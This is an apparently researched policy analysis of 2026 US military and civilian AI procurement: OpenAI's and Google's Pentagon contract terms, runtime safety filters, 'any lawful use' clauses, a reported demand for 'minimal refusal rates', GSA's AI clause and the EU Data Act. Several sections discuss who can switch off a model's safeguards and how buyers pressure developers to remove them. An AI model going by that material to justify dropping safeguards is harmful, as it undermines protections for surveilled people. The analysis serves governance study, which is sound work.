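Google's clause on surveillance and weapons, which PYMNTS reproduces, states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either purpose "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should not" may express only a wish, unlike "shall not", which normally creates a duty. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts say that the clause doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. The clause is also ambiguous, because the words about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well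 as to weapons. If they do, the clause doesn't even discourage mass surveillance, as long as humans oversee it.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance, whereas Google's offered no such guarantee. As Bullock read the reported terms, Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

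The Intercept's documents are not enough to compare OpenAI's oversight terms with Google's and xAI's. The OpenAI amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government has blacked out entirely. The released Google and xAI files have no such section, but they are older, and the government hadn't yet released those two companies' contracts for classified networks, so the absence means little.

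Google can still turn down a military project before it starts. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million prize competition to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reported that the decision followed an ethics review, according to internal records that Bloomberg reviewed. A general licence to use Gemini, Google's main model, gives the company fewer chances to refuse, because the Pentagon doesn't have to propose each new use to Google first.

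### Who decides what is lawful

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, examined OpenAI's terms in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Her main objection is that the limits refer to laws and policies that the government itself interprets. OpenAI and the Pentagon may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but if government lawyers change their reading, officials can act on it at once.

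She has a similar worry about the word "intentionally" in the March wording. Suppose an analyst asks the model to search purchased location data for foreign agents at a port, and it also profiles 3,000 American dockworkers. The analyst wasn't trying to monitor the dockworkers, so the Pentagon could say it had kept to the contract. OpenAI could reply that anyone would have expected the profiles. The published text doesn't define "domestic surveillance", so either side could be right.

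OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the model for it. This is some reassurance about the officials who negotiated the deal, but it doesn't bind their successors to the same view of the law.

Tillipman's other objection concerns remedies. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. A payment to OpenAI two years afterwards would not help the dockworkers. If the Pentagon instead uses an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that falls outside most procurement rules, the company has only the remedies it negotiated.

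OpenAI hasn't said which type of agreement it signed. Documents that The Intercept obtained show amendments to OpenAI's July 2025 prototype deal, and Tillipman identifies Anthropic's award from the same month as an other transaction. OpenAI's agreement is probably one too, which would make its unpublished clauses on disputes especially important.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it doesn't expect this to happen. Tillipman replies that termination comes after the misuse and removes the whole system. She adds that termination might not even be possible. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to rely so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

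Dependence could therefore weaken OpenAI's contract even if its wording stays the same, because the right to terminate becomes less useful once the military depends on the model for its planning. The Pentagon can reduce this problem by keeping several suppliers, because it then has less reason to stop any one of them from leaving.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's best answer to these objections is its "safety stack", the runtime safeguards that the company itself operates and updates. A filter can stop a use before it does harm, which a lawsuit cannot do. Tillipman accepts that this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, but she asks what happens if the filter blocks something lawful.

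For example, an analyst might ask the model who visited a foreign consulate last month. Government lawyers might have approved the request because the target is a foreign official, but the filter could still block it after detecting American names. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the filter, while the Pentagon has a contractual right to use the system for all lawful purposes. It is unclear from the published text which takes precedence.

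Hegseth's order of January 2026, which tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", suggests how the Pentagon would answer. Tillipman thinks this wording could cover filters as well as contract terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March that he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He didn't claim that the contract settles the matter, and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

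Lock-in would then help OpenAI keep its filter, and the filter would be at risk if a rival caught up, as in the numerical example of the agency and its ban on tracking.

The Pentagon also tried to make the model refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document the Pentagon released to The Intercept called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of the contract with the same contract number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed to Biddle that the text was the signed contract, but told him hours later to disregard the confirmation. None of the released files is marked as a draft.

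If OpenAI's account is right, the company refused a term that the Pentagon wanted and still won the classified work. If the account is wrong, OpenAI promised a model that rarely refuses, and "full discretion" over the filters would matter less.

Under Google's reported terms, the government would get the change it wanted in the consulate example, because Google would have to help adjust the filter. Google could perhaps argue over how quickly or how much to adjust it. OpenAI's position became less secure in September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations against Anthropic. By that court's reasoning, a filter that OpenAI designed to block some military requests could also count as a supply chain risk.

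### Employee protests in 2018 and 2026

Protests seem to have led OpenAI to tighten its contract. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and many users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new surveillance wording came within three days of the original announcement.

Google's employees had less success, and the company has announced no change to the contract in response to their protests. More than 600 of them wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject classified work, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. In May, employees at DeepMind's London office sought union recognition and asked Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune (2026). Turner resigned, and in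 *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) he called Google's restrictions "even weaker than OpenAI's". *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the contracts in June. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, did the same in October and was interviewed for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

The protest was smaller than the one over Maven and harder to organise. A former employee who resigned in 2018 told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists after Maven. Some staff didn't know about the 2026 deal. Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing them.

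OpenAI was more vulnerable to pressure from its customers. A ChatGPT user can switch to Claude in a few minutes, and enough people did so to make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Public pressure worked on OpenAI partly because its ordinary users weren't locked in.

### Use since the agreements

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google. Warren wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond "lawful operational use". She requested the full contracts and asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February.

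Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, has grown quickly. Gemini became its first outside model in December 2025, and the platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31. An official said the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock".

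Having many users doesn't by itself make a platform hard to leave. Someone who uses Gemini to draft a memo can use ChatGPT for the next one. The Pentagon counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) by May, and those could be harder to move. But in September, an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect to an email inbox. With a paid Claude account at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

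The classified systems matter more for these agreements. By September, users of Palantir's Maven system, the successor to the project that Google left in 2018, had moved to ChatGPT and Grok. Michael told reporters that the users liked the new ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He also said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake.

Nobody has publicly described a case in which OpenAI's filter blocked a military request, or in which the Pentagon asked Google to loosen a filter. Both could have happened many times, since the work is secret. OpenAI said in September that its tools block uses that cross its red lines, but gave no examples. The Pentagon has shown under these agreements that it can put the new models to work quickly, but neither company has shown that it can stop a use it has promised to prevent.

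### Whether the limits eroded

Compared with the companies' earlier policies, the 2026 agreements are much looser on all three points.

| | What is forbidden | Who interprets it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until January 2024 | All military use | OpenAI | OpenAI, except for customers who came through Microsoft |
| OpenAI, since March 2026 | Intentional surveillance of Americans and some automated decisions, including some about weapons | The government first, though OpenAI decides what its filters block | OpenAI, unless the lawful-use clause overrides its filters |
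| Google, 2018 to February 2025 | Weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms | Google | Google |
| Google, since April 2026, as reported | Little or nothing that the law allows | The government | Courts and Congress |

Dropping the old policies doesn't count as erosion under the definition used for the other cases, because they ended before the Pentagon became a direct customer for these models. A proper test for erosion would compare the use restrictions in the July 2025 contracts with those in the 2026 contracts, but neither company has published the earlier ones. OpenAI's new wording in March, the only change with clear dates for both the old and new versions, made the limit stricter.

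Dependence also doesn't explain why Google's terms are looser than OpenAI's. When Google signed in April, military staff had been using Gemini on GenAI.mil for more than four months, while OpenAI's model wasn't yet on the platform. If lock-in gave suppliers bargaining power, Google should have been better able to keep its limits. Perhaps memo-writing on an unclassified platform created too little lock-in to matter, or Google's managers cared less about the limits than OpenAI's did.

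The Pentagon's outside options fit the order of events better. In late February, it was pushing out the one model its classified work relied on. Although xAI had already agreed to supply Grok, the Pentagon had good reason to want OpenAI as well, and it could give Altman a few sentences on surveillance without losing much. By late April, it had contracts with both xAI and OpenAI and could manage without Google. Two contracts are too few to prove this, especially when one is known mostly through a single news report, but they suggest that the number of willing rivals influenced the terms more than the Pentagon's existing use of OpenAI's or Google's models.

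## US procurement rules that demand both portability and "any lawful use"

In January 2026, before OpenAI and Google negotiated their classified agreements, Hegseth told Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. In March, GSA, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed similar language. Hegseth and GSA also both wanted AI suppliers to be easier to replace. GSA dropped its lawful-use terms in June after companies objected, so military and civilian agencies now appear to buy AI on quite different terms.

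### Hegseth's memo

The Pentagon's memo of January 9 (Department of War, 2026) is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted new models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

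In the memo, Hegseth gave his purchasing chief 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" wording to any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. He also directed the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work. The memo contains no sample wording and no exception for a developer that considers its model too unreliable for a task. In practice, officials had some discretion, since OpenAI got extra limits into a contract that permits all lawful purposes.

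Hegseth also wanted the military to be able to replace parts of its AI systems as quickly as the commercial market produces better ones. Programme managers must require modular open systems and documentation good enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. For example, if Palantir built a planning system around one developer's model, another developer should be able to connect its own model without Palantir's help.

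The 30-day target could weaken or strengthen dependence. A military that switches models every few months gets used to switching and has less reason to stay with any one model. But if it always wants the newest version, it needs the developer to keep cooperating, as the D.C. Circuit pointed out in the Anthropic case.

### GSA's draft for civilian agencies

On March 6, a week after the government moved to exclude Anthropic, GSA published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts that agencies across the government use to buy commercial products and services.

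The draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the contractor's or the developer's "discretionary policies", but did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. If an agency asked a model to track people who were not under investigation, and this was legal, the developer could no longer rely on its usage policy, or on a filter that enforced it, to block the request. It could, however, leave in place a refusal that it had trained into the model.

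This exception would have given developers a reason to move their limits out of filters and into training. The limits would probably have become cruder, because a filter is easier to adjust for one customer than a model's training is. Tillipman adds in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026) that it isn't always possible to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from the software around it.

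An agency and its supplier could agree to change the ban on refusals for a particular order, so an agency that wanted a restricted model could still have bought one. But Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms.

The portability requirements were more detailed than anything in Hegseth's memo. Contractors had to let agencies export their prompts, conversation histories, uploaded documents and knowledge bases in open formats, with the links between records intact, so that another system could rebuild them. They could not use proprietary technology that would "create vendor dependencies". They also had to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version of a model for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn.

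Even with these rights, an agency that switched vendors would have had to retrain its staff and test the replacement. The draft would have made testing easier by letting the government run its own automated tests on a system at any time and requiring the contractor to provide the tools to do so. Because the government would have owned the tests, an agency could have run the same ones on a rival's model before deciding whether to switch.

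Contractors who identified a change that weakened a system's safety guardrails or made its answers less truthful also had to report it within seven days. The draft therefore removed limits on what agencies could do while adding protections for them, as one would expect from a powerful customer.

GSA also wanted these duties to apply to the company that built the model, even if that company had no contract with the government. The draft made the contractor responsible for the compliance of every firm that provided, operated or licensed the AI, and it overrode any conflicting terms those firms had set. Tillipman describes a small company that sells a document analysis tool built on Claude. The small company would have had to ensure that Anthropic followed the government's rules, with little power to do so. If it wrongly certified that Anthropic had complied, it might have faced a fraud claim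 for three times the government's losses.

### The government's reasons

Hegseth's memo justifies its orders mainly by the need to stay ahead of other countries. The argument made in the Anthropic dispute, that elected leaders should decide how to use a tool within the law, also applies to civilian agencies. For example, if Congress has told a benefits office to investigate fraud, a software company's policy could prevent the office from using the best available method.

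Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits partly because they didn't create a risk that the supplier would disable the system during an operation. Testing can reduce the risk of an unexpected refusal, but it can't cover policy changes the developer makes afterward.

The government also feared depending on one firm. This is a strong argument for portability, because an agency that can switch suppliers doesn't have to accept whatever its current one decides. It is a weaker argument for lawful-use terms, since a developer that promises to allow every lawful use can still raise its price, neglect security or go out of business.

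Tillipman thinks the best defence of GSA's approach is that most agencies lack the expertise to negotiate such terms themselves. A strong standard clause would protect an office with one overworked contracting officer and nobody who understands language models.

### Overdue requirements in a badly built package

Tillipman supports many of GSA's aims. She thinks the government has bought AI without enough testing, transparency or protection against dependence, and that it should insist on the right to leave a supplier. She would keep the portability duties, the testing rights and the limits on what developers can do with government data. But she objects to GSA combining these with rules about how companies design and run their products, and putting everything into a single clause for ordinary commercial purchases.

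The refusal ban is the clearest example of the problem. Developers often block medical or legal questions because the model might give a confident wrong answer. Under the draft, a contractor that kept such a filter might break the ban on discretionary refusals, but removing it might break a separate requirement that the system be truthful. Tillipman points out that the draft didn't settle who would bear the loss if an agency then relied on a wrong answer. The ban also covered every kind of AI, including image recognition and autonomous systems, where a developer's limits may be ordinary safety engineering.

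She accepts that some refusals only protect a company's reputation, and that removing them wouldn't make the answers worse. But the draft didn't distinguish between these refusals, refusals based on reliability, and restrictions that protect third parties, such as a ban on tracking. Restrictions that protect third parties may have nothing to do with whether the model's answers are correct.

Tillipman criticized even the parts she liked. A right to export data lets an agency leave a vendor, but a ban on all technology that creates dependence would dictate how companies build their products. Secret tests prevent developers from training a model to pass them, but a company that fails one can't easily correct the problem or challenge the result. She prefers published criteria and a chance to correct failures.

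The burden would have fallen most heavily on small and medium-sized companies, since large ones have departments for government work. If small suppliers had left the market, agencies would have had fewer alternatives, and the clause might have increased the dependence that GSA wanted to reduce. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment sent to GSA, similarly warned that the draft would undermine its objectives.

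### How GSA changed the clause

The revised draft that GSA published on June 17 removed both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Under the draft, agencies could use a model only for the work described in the contract, and only with its commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). A developer could argue that its ordinary filters are part of its commercial product.

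| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any Schedule contract for AI | When a language model processes government data, with some exceptions | When the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles its data |
| Refusals based on company policy | Banned | Ban removed | No sign that the ban returned |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" | An absolute duty | "Reasonable efforts" |
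| Companies further down the chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |

The June draft required every model to be truthful and politically neutral, and it dropped the earlier allowance for commercial efforts. It still worried companies whose models decline some questions, because a filter that blocks sensitive topics could look like bias. Pullin and colleagues, who advise contractors, suggested keeping a record of relevant government questions that a model had declined to answer.

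GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that contractors would have to certify facts that model developers don't normally disclose, such as whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign laws. It asked GSA not to punish a contractor when a developer refused to cooperate. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious objections.

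At the end of September, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules without a formal rulemaking. GSA adopted several of the companies' suggestions (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Nvidia had argued that duties should depend on who handles the data and not on who wrote the model, and the final clause largely follows that principle. A developer that only publishes its weights and never handles government data should therefore avoid most of the duties.

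The clause took effect on October 19, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A formal rulemaking will follow, so the terms could change again. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

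It is less clear what happened to the portability duties. Neither law firm's summary of the June draft mentions them, nor does Will's account of the final text.

The final clause still overrides a developer's terms of service where the two conflict. But because GSA removed the right to any lawful use, a usage policy that forbids tracking no longer clearly conflicts with the clause. An agency that dislikes the policy can suspend the model and buy another. The agency must still be told within seven days if a change weakens the model's guardrails.

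On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, offering agencies 40% off Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The discount doesn't show which uses Anthropic permits, but GSA, the government's civilian buyer, was seeking more business with a company that the Pentagon had excluded for insisting on restrictions.

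### Why portability and lawful use are different problems

Hegseth's memo and GSA's March draft treat a usage policy much like a proprietary file format, because both can let a supplier obstruct an agency's work. A developer could use either one to demand better terms. But a usage policy that bans tracking also protects residents, whereas keeping an agency's records in an obscure format benefits nobody outside the company.

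Portability would also solve much of the government's problem with usage policies. In the earlier example, the locked-in agency accepts the ban, at a cost of 120, because leaving would cost 140. If portability cut the switching cost from 50 to 10, leaving would cost only 100. The agency would then move its work to the rival's model, and the developer could keep its ban.

Unlike portability, a lawful-use rule prevents a developer from selling to the agency at all unless it drops its bans on lawful uses. The rule matters most when every good developer has the same ban. If they all refused to help with mass surveillance, portability wouldn't help an agency that wanted to carry it out, because it would have no willing developer to switch to. A lawful-use rule would put pressure on all of them at once.

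The pressure to accept "any lawful use" terms doesn't depend on lock-in, since Hegseth's order covers first-time buyers as well as dependent ones. A new customer has no earlier limits to weaken. When officials add the terms to an existing contract, they do weaken its limits, but they do so because of a rule that applies to every supplier.

Dependence may still have helped produce the rule. The Pentagon made the same demand of Anthropic, whose model it was already using, before Hegseth extended it to every supplier. Officials may have noticed the restrictions only because they had started to rely on the model. Or they may have objected to any private limit on the military, as the memo's language suggests.

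### Limits in statute

Congress could set limits on military AI that apply to every supplier, but Axios reported that by late April 2026 it was far from passing any. Advocacy groups hoped to add limits to the annual defence authorisation bill, which committees in both chambers planned to take up that summer. Congress had still set no such limit on autonomous weapons when Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth in July.

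The group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, reasoning that a person who has less than a few seconds to consider a target can only approve whatever the system recommends. Five seconds is still very little time to check whether a vehicle is carrying soldiers or a family, so the rule would set a minimum but wouldn't guarantee good judgement. The group also wants Congress to require thorough checks of AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, is also asking for better testing and for more openness about the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies.

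A statute would work well with "any lawful use" clauses, because those clauses permit only what the law allows. If Congress banned the use of purchased location data to track Americans, every such contract, including Google's, would exclude that use from the day the ban took effect. No developer would have to renegotiate, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid the limit by switching suppliers. Government lawyers would still be the first to interpret the ban, and outsiders would rarely learn how they had applied it to classified work.

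## Contract and technical designs that keep a safeguard in force

After officers had begun to rely on Claude, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over who could make exceptions to the two bans. They could have settled this in the original contract, along with how they would end the relationship if they disagreed. But the two sides can change even a better contract whenever they both want to, and the residents or patients whom a use restriction protects have no say. Several of the designs below try to fix this by giving an outsider a role.

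### Restrictions, interpreters and fast decisions

A contract can make a use restriction an essential term, so the developer can end the contract if the customer breaks it. Otherwise the developer may have to persuade a court that the breach was serious, and may win only money. The term gives the whole institution a reason to comply, because a breach by one department puts the entire service at risk.

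That threat is often too large to be believable. A developer is unlikely to cut off a hospital because one manager misused the model, and a government may not let the developer leave at all. The contract should therefore also allow the developer to block only the forbidden use, as Microsoft did when it disabled particular subscriptions and left the Israeli defence ministry's other services running. An essential term binds a US agency less than it would bind a hospital because, as Tillipman explains, the government can end a federal contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work.

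Tillipman thinks a ban on intentional surveillance needs either a definition that covers foreseeable by-products or a procedure for handling them. Suppose a hospital asks for a list of patients who missed appointments, and the model adds each patient's immigration status. The procedure would require staff to delete the immigration data and record what happened, regardless of their intent.

The contract also has to name who interprets the restriction. If one side does, the other has to worry that the interpretation will change once the institution depends on the model. If the two sides instead choose a neutral expert at signing and require decisions within days, both have a reason to avoid extreme interpretations, because the expert would probably reject them.

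British construction law offers a precedent. Either party to a building contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide, and both must follow the decision unless a court or arbitrator later reverses it. But most building disputes are about money, so a court can correct a wrong decision afterwards, whereas it couldn't undo a month of surveillance.

Much therefore depends on whether the disputed use continues while the expert decides. If it does, an official with a bad argument can still get several days of surveillance, but if it stops, the developer can interrupt the customer's work by making a bad complaint. One answer is to pause the use and make the losing side pay for the delay. This would still be too slow for an officer who has minutes to act. An expert who hopes for more work may also favour the side that offers more of it.

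### Making a relaxation expensive and visible

In the earlier example, a developer that values the ban on tracking at 100 will agree to lift it once the model is embedded, because the agency would pay up to 120. Suppose the contract also requires the developer to pay 30 to a legal fund for residents if it ever lifts the ban. The developer would then want at least 130, so the ban would stay. The payment also makes threats less effective, because a developer that values the ban at 150 would now give way only to a penalty above 180.

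The two sides could agree to delete the payment. To prevent this, the contract could give the fund its own right to claim the money, or a trustee could hold it from the start. The design fails if the forbidden use becomes worth much more to the agency, or if a minister wants it regardless of the payment. An official might also come to see the payment as a fee for permission. No published AI contract appears to include such a term, so the case for it is theoretical.

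A developer can also promise to publish the old and new wording before it relaxes any safeguard, which gives employees, other customers and journalists time to object. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days of a public backlash, and Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 after newspapers described the archive. But Google's employees failed to change their company's contract, so publicity seems to help mainly when the developer has something to lose.

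Public notice works badly for classified contracts, and it can provoke the customer. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press as one reason to consider the company a risk. A rule that the developer must announce every relaxation of a safeguard on its website 60 days in advance might offend the customer less than a statement in the middle of a negotiation, since the customer would have accepted the rule at signing.

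### Integrators and second suppliers

When an integrator stands between the developer and the customer, limits on the model's use may be spread across several contracts. Tillipman points out that the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model. Suppose the developer forbids the integrator to allow surveillance, but the integrator's contract with the agency permits every lawful use. The agency could then conduct lawful surveillance without breaching its contract. The developer could act only against the integrator, and the agency may be the integrator's largest customer.

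The same restriction therefore has to appear in every contract in the chain, and the integrator should have to report suspected breaches. The developer also needs a written right to ask how the customer is using its model, which would have made Anthropic's question about the Venezuela operation routine. These terms change the integrator's incentives only if it stands to lose more by staying silent than by annoying its customer. They can also go too far, as GSA's first draft did when it made small contractors responsible for the conduct of large developers.

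A second supplier mainly changes the first supplier's incentives, because the customer can move work away from a developer that raises prices or neglects security. For this to work, the second model has to be in regular use. The Pentagon had other developers' models available and moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months. In contrast, agencies that had dropped their other security products found Microsoft hard to leave. Standard connections, like those in modular weapons systems, make a second supplier cheaper to keep.

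However, a second supplier can undermine a use restriction. If only the first developer bans tracking, the agency can send that work to the second. A customer that accepts the restriction could prevent this by adopting it as its own policy and writing it into both contracts, but this doesn't help when the customer wants to escape the restriction.

### An agreed exit

An exit clause can require the developer to keep the service running during a handover and bar the customer from punishing the developer for leaving. The developer then can't threaten a sudden shutdown, and the customer has less reason to hold on to the developer by force. The contract's restriction on how the model is used has to stay in force until the service ends. Otherwise a customer could give notice and spend a six-month handover using the model in ways the contract had forbidden.

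A hospital can waive termination fees and claims for damages, so it can easily promise not to punish a developer. A government's promise is weaker, because one agency's contract probably can't stop other officials from using powers a legislature has given them. Anthropic's repeated offers to help with a transition didn't prevent Hegseth's designation. That is a reason to agree on an exit before a dispute begins, but it also shows that a government may place little value on a peaceful exit.

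### Who can switch off a technical limit

Technical limits can stop a forbidden use as it happens, but whoever controls them can usually remove them. Control shifts to the customer when the model moves from the supplier's cloud to the customer's network.

| Design | Who can switch it off on the supplier's cloud | Who can switch it off on the customer's network |
|---|---|---|
| Limit trained into the model | The developer, by replacing the model | Neither side alone, unless the customer can retrain the weights |
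| Company-run runtime safeguard | The developer | The customer, because it runs the software |
| Access that depends on custody of the weights | The developer, which can grant or suspend access | The customer keeps its copy, and the developer can withhold only later versions |
| Usage logs open to an independent auditor | The developer, though the auditor should notice a gap | The customer, though the auditor should notice a gap |

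When a model runs on its developer's own cloud, the developer can switch off almost every safeguard. The customer can't remove them, but no technical barrier stops the developer from doing so to please the customer. Public notice and independent audits make it harder to remove safeguards quietly. If the model runs on a third company's cloud, that company may control some of the filters and logs, so its contract needs the same terms as an integrator's.

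A limit trained into the model binds the developer as well as the customer, because the developer can't relax it for one customer without producing another version of the model. This approach suits a ban on designing biological weapons better than a ban on surveillance, which is harder to recognise from a single request. It can also block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found.

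A runtime safeguard can take more into account, such as a pattern of requests over several weeks, and the developer can correct a mistake the same day. OpenAI relies on this design for its classified work. If the safeguard runs on a customer's own network, the developer and the customer could set it up so that both must approve any change. No published agreement appears to work this way. A hospital would also need a way to override a faulty safeguard in an emergency.

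Whoever holds the weights can decide whether the model runs. If only the developer holds them, it can suspend the service at once, so a cautious customer may ask for its own copy. An outside custodian could be a compromise. Software companies already deposit source code with firms that release it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. With a model, it would be safer for the custodian to run the service than to hand over the weights, and it should do so only if the developer has collapsed or abandoned its customers. Refusing to lift a restriction should not count as abandonment. The custodian would need expensive computers and skilled staff, and there is no public example of a custodian running a large commercial model this way.

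Usage logs make misuse more likely to be discovered, though they don't prevent it. An independent auditor bound to secrecy could read a sample of the logs and report whether the customer had followed the restriction, without showing the developer any private records. In the Israeli case, such an auditor could have checked what Microsoft couldn't see because of its privacy promise. The State Department's discovery of the 2023 email intrusion is good evidence that logs are useful when somebody examines them. This design fails if the customer decides what to record, or if nobody has to act on the auditor's report.

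### The European Union's switching rules

The EU's Data Act (full text on EUR-Lex), which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires cloud suppliers to let customers leave. A supplier can require no more than two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the move while keeping the service running, and the customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the supplier must explain why within 14 working days of the request and may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once. These rights also cover contracts signed before the Act applied, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

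Whether the EU Data Act covers an AI model depends on how the supplier sells it. Gauci (2026) argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that the Act probably applies when businesses use a model through a programming interface and pay by the amount of text, because they are in effect buying computing power. It probably doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot subscription, because the customer is buying answers. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which services are covered.

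From 12 January 2027, suppliers can no longer charge customers for switching, including for sending their data out. But Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees, charges for moving data between two services they use side by side, and their own migration costs. The customer's own costs can be by far the largest. In the six computer purchases that GAO examined in 1980, converting programs and running the old and new machines together made up nearly 80% of the switching cost.

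A hospital could take its prompts, its documents and the model's answers to a new supplier, but not the old supplier's intellectual property. Gauci finds nothing in the Act that would let a customer obtain a model's weights. Suppliers of software services must offer open interfaces free of charge, but they don't have to help the customer get equally good results from the next service. If a supplier has built most of a service for one customer and doesn't sell it widely, the ban on switching charges doesn't apply, though the customer can still leave.

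The rules may become weaker for older contracts. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed exemptions for smaller suppliers and custom-made services. These would apply to contracts signed by 12 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). A draft that the member states discussed in June would also let suppliers charge customers proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. Two committees of the European Parliament want to delete the exemptions, partly because suppliers might relabel standard products as custom-made. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with Parliament, which industry groups didn't expect to be ready before early 2027.

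A customer signing a contract now would therefore benefit from writing its exit rights into it. The Commission has published voluntary standard clauses on switching, termination and continuity of service. BCLP's *EU Data Act* (2025) notes that these clauses leave out early-termination penalties, so the two sides have to settle those themselves.

The Act is much less useful to a developer that wants to keep a restriction in force. Its switching rules protect customers that leave, but the Act has no comparable procedure for a developer that stops serving a customer over a breach. It also leaves governments' powers over defence and national security unchanged.

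### The agency's choice when switching costs 10

Suppose open interfaces, a second supplier and a ready set of tests cut the agency's switching cost from 50 to 10. Leaving then costs the agency 100, less than the 120 it loses from the ban, so its threat to leave is credible again. The Data Act alone probably wouldn't cut the switching cost this far, because so much of it is the agency's own work.

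| What the agency gets over three years | Switching cost of 50 | Switching cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and accepts the ban | 180 | 180 |
| Goes to the rival | 160 | 200 |
| Forces the developer to lift the ban, at a cost of 110 | 190 | 190 |

Safeguards that protect the agency become stronger. Without a ban, the agency would now leave over slow security fixes that cost it more than 100, instead of 140, so the developer can't neglect those fixes as much. Burnat and Davidson reach a similar result in a different way.

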